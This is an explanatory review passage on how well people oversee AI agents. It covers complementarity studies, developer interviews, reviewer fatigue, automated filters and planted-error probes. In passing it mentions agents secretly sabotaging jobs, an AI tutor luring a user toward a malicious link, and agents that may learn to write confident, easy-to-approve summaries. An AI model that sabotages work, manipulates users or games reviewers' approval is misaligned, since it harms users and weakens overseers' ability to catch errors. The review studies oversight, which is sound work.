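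The researchers assembled 1,886 items from nine sources, covering specialist knowledge, factual questions, long texts and the detection of deception. More than 420 crowdworkers answered alone, with three to five people per item. GPT-5-mini, a small 2025 model from OpenAI, answered each item 20 times. For each item, the researchers took the most common answer from the people and the most common answer from the AI. They excluded one source on which the AI was almost always right. They used 40% of the remaining items to work out when to prefer the people's answer, then tested that rule on the other 952.

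The AI alone was right on 68.9% of those items, and people were right on 49.9%. The best combination reached 69.3%, about four more correct answers out of 952 than the AI alone, a difference that could easily be chance.

Only 8.9% of items were ones that the AI got wrong and people got right. The rest of this table follows from the published totals:

| | People right | People wrong |
|---|---|---|
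| AI right | 41.0% | 27.9% |
| AI wrong | 8.9% | 22.2% |

A perfect rule for choosing between the person's answer and the AI's would have gained about 9 percentage points, but the actual rule gained 0.4. Choosing well was difficult because, when only one of them was right, the AI was right about three times in four. Any rule that handed many decisions to people would have replaced more correct answers with wrong ones than the reverse.

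The researchers tried to use the AI's confidence to find the items where people could help. In one analysis of 191 items, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well (about 80%, where 50% is guessing). But it was no better than guessing on the three deception tasks. On two of those tasks, people had the most to add because their errors differed most from the AI's.

Low confidence also mainly marked questions that were hard for both the AI and people. On the 122 test items where the AI was least confident for the type of task, it was right 37.7% of the time and people were right 35.2% of the time. Giving all of these items to people would have corrected 19 of the AI's errors and introduced 22 new ones. A confidence score estimates whether the AI is right, but the rule also needed an estimate of whether people would do better.

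Showing people the AI's answers didn't solve the problem. When participants saw its two most likely answers with short explanations, their accuracy on these items rose by 17 points where the AI was right but by a non-significant 5 points where it was wrong. Another design, which split each question into parts and asked people about the parts on which the AI was unsure, failed on every deception item. In one conversation, an AI tutor was trying to get a user to click a malicious link, but the program turned the conversation into ten questions about gardening and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

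An earlier study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), had a better result. It tested only factual questions, and combining people with the AI reached 89.3% accuracy, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. People in that study were right 80.6% of the time, much closer to the AI's accuracy than in the later study.

The larger study's participants were not specialists, and they answered questions instead of supervising work they knew, so the results don't show that people are useless as overseers. In the task closest to agent supervision, participants read records of agents that might have been secretly sabotaging a job. They judged correctly 42% of the time and the AI 58%, but people and the AI often noticed different things. People recognised familiar kinds of fraud, while the AI noticed details such as a payment of the wrong amount. Xu and colleagues suggest dividing cases between people and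 the AI by type instead of by confidence, but they haven't tested this yet.

### Goals, steps and standards

In a recommendation experiment, the question stays the same and the researcher knows the answer. Neither is true of the work described in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), which reports interviews with 17 experienced software developers in July and August 2025. Developers often worked out what they wanted while planning with the agent, and they couldn't always predict how much detail it needed. One described an agent that made an important technical decision, forgot it hours later and made a different one, leaving a "hodgepodge".

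When developers asked an agent to fix a mistake, they felt they had to review all the code again, because the agent might have changed something else. The agent's code was also harder to review than their own would have been. One developer spent a long time understanding it to make a change as small as adjusting a font size.

The developers rarely watched agents work. They put their effort into instructions and plans beforehand and into reviewing the result, which is consistent with Chen and colleagues' finding that plans did more to prevent problems than to help people stop them. During a run, they noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as the agent taking unusually long. Dhanorkar and colleagues think the developers rarely watched partly because they gave agents small tasks, which may not have needed watching. Not watching could cause more harm on longer tasks.

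The developers relied on four shortcuts when they reviewed finished work:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.
- They treated passed tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, the summaries or the agent's reasons for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject.

Experiments suggest that the first two shortcuts are unreliable. People in He and colleagues' study trusted faulty plans as often as sound ones, and Dissanayake's participants missed most of the defects that passed the tests. The fourth shortcut undermines safety because people check least where they are least able to notice a mistake. One developer also felt safer when two agents agreed, but agreement is good evidence only if the agents don't tend to make the same mistakes.

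Not everyone worked this way. One developer read and approved every line of code that would go into a larger system, while others checked prototypes lightly, which is reasonable if little depends on them. The interviews record what people say they do, so they can't show how many errors each shortcut lets through. Also, 12 of the 17 people interviewed worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do.

An agent can also store a wrong result and reuse it, so that one error affects several later steps, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes. If an agent reads the wrong price at step 3, its calculation at step 7 may be correct for that price. A reviewer who sees only step 7 has no reason to reject it. Under a laboratory measure that scores each output separately, approving step 7 would count as appropriate reliance, even though the final result is wrong.

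Many organisations limit the damage by having agents work for only short stretches. The same paper cites a survey of 86 deployed systems, of which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results.

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) is one of the few studies to count who catches errors in long, real work. In three experiments, a scientist worked with a team of AI agents. The scientist caught between 8% and 18% of the corrected errors that someone else had made, often by seeing from a plot that the result made no scientific sense. The agents more often diagnosed problems from code and logs. These percentages include only errors that somebody found, so the scientist's error detection rate is unknown.

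People sometimes disagree about what counts as an error. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* found that users failed to notice some assumptions and, separately, that their standards for a correct answer were subjective and changed as they worked. Turan had an AI play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, each of whom labeled 125 agent actions. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the cautious reviewer called only 45 safe. Someone who approved exactly those 87 would have zero overreliance by the pragmatic standard and at least 53% by the cautious standard. Real reviewers may disagree more or less than these simulated ones.

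### Checking alongside other work

Laboratory participants usually have one job, judging the AI's output, whereas people who use an agent are trying to get something else done. The professional testers who blocked only 14% of dangerous commands were in the middle of a coding task, which is one possible reason for the low rate.

Even people whose only job is to check may not have time to do it properly. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked experts in psychology and computer science to oversee an AI that graded student tests. The experts had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every test, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrate on borderline grades. The workshops explored how people experience the job and what interface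 they would want, so they give no evidence that these approaches catch more errors.

### Whether agents make their reviewers worse

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents weakens the abilities that supervision requires. Agents produce plans, reasons and actions faster than people can read them and repeatedly ask for approval, so people cope by approving quickly. Because people do less of the work themselves, they also lose the skill and the knowledge of the situation they need to notice mistakes. Bainbridge made much the same argument about industrial plants in 1983.

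The newer part of the argument concerns a feedback loop. If a company trains its agents using approvals as a sign of success, tired users will reward whatever is easiest to approve. Agents may then learn to write confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which makes careful review even less likely.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a related effect that can occur even if reviewers don't get tired. Training on human feedback removes the errors that people notice and leaves those they don't. Suppose an agent makes 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and people catch 80% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones, or 50 of the 100. If training removes exactly the errors they caught, 10 obvious and 40 subtle ones remain. The same people would now catch 16 of those 50, so their detection rate would fall from 50% to 32% even though they are no worse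 at checking. Fewer errors would still get through than before (34 instead of 50).

These claims have uneven support. Experiments have shown that people respond less to repeated warnings, as the students who installed phone apps did within three weeks. Mitchell and colleagues also cite studies in which people who used AI lost skills or thought less critically, but one of their main examples measured brain activity in people writing essays, a task quite different from supervising an agent. They present no new experiment and describe the feedback loop as potential. A direct test would follow people who supervise agents for months and measure how well they find errors with and without the agent.

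Some people will object that users will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks the person to authorise actions partway through a long plan. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that adaptation will fail. The developers' shortcuts are an adaptation, and some may be good.

### Fewer checks, or automated ones

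Mitchell and colleagues largely favour replacing constant approval with fewer requests at better-chosen moments. They recommend keeping sign-offs for decisions that need human judgement, grouping related actions into one review, and letting software check whatever doesn't need a person. They also say companies need to provide breaks, rotation and practice without AI, because a better interface can't restore a lost skill.

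Turan's simulation shows how checking fewer actions could be safer. Its simulated reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further review until its reliability reaches 20%. When this reviewer checked every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it checked only the 64% of actions selected using an AI's risk scores. Nobody has yet fitted the assumed fatigue curve to data from real people reviewing agents.

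An automated filter can also make a reviewer's stops more likely to be justified when errors are rare. Suppose one action in 1,000 is bad, and a filter sends the reviewer 90% of bad actions and 1% of good ones. The reviewer sees about 11 actions instead of 1,000, and about one in 12 of them is bad. If the reviewer still stops 70% of the bad actions they see and 10% of the good ones, 39% of their stops are justified, up from 0.7%. They also make about one needless stop instead of 100.

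However, the filter and the reviewer together stop only 63% of bad actions, compared with 70% for a reviewer who checks everything without tiring. The filter makes the work safer only if the reviewer would otherwise become careless, or if seeing fewer actions helps them catch more than 78% of the bad ones that reach them. The search experiments suggest it might help, since people find a larger share of targets when targets are more common. But in Yan's experiment, people who saw only the actions an AI had flagged approved no less overreach than people who saw everything.

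Choosing when to involve a person is also difficult, as the 1,886-item study found. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, one system needed people to review 39.2% of its work, while the other needed them to review 29.6%. The gap may reflect how well each system identified the cases that needed a person.

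Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. Airports already do this by projecting pictures of weapons onto the X-rays of passengers' bags. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T that appeared in 10% of 250 trials. The students found more of these Ts when the researchers added 50 trials with feedback, whether all or only half of the added trials contained a T. The students also raised hardly any false alarms.

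The planted targets helped people find only targets that looked like them. When students searched for both Ts and Os, the benefit for each letter depended on how often the researchers had planted it. If the same is true when people supervise agents, planting commands that delete files would do little to help them notice a command that sends data to an outside server. Planting targets worked better than several other remedies that Becker and colleagues review. Making people wait before they answered did not eliminate the prevalence effect, and showing them which parts of the picture they hadn't looked at did not reduce it.
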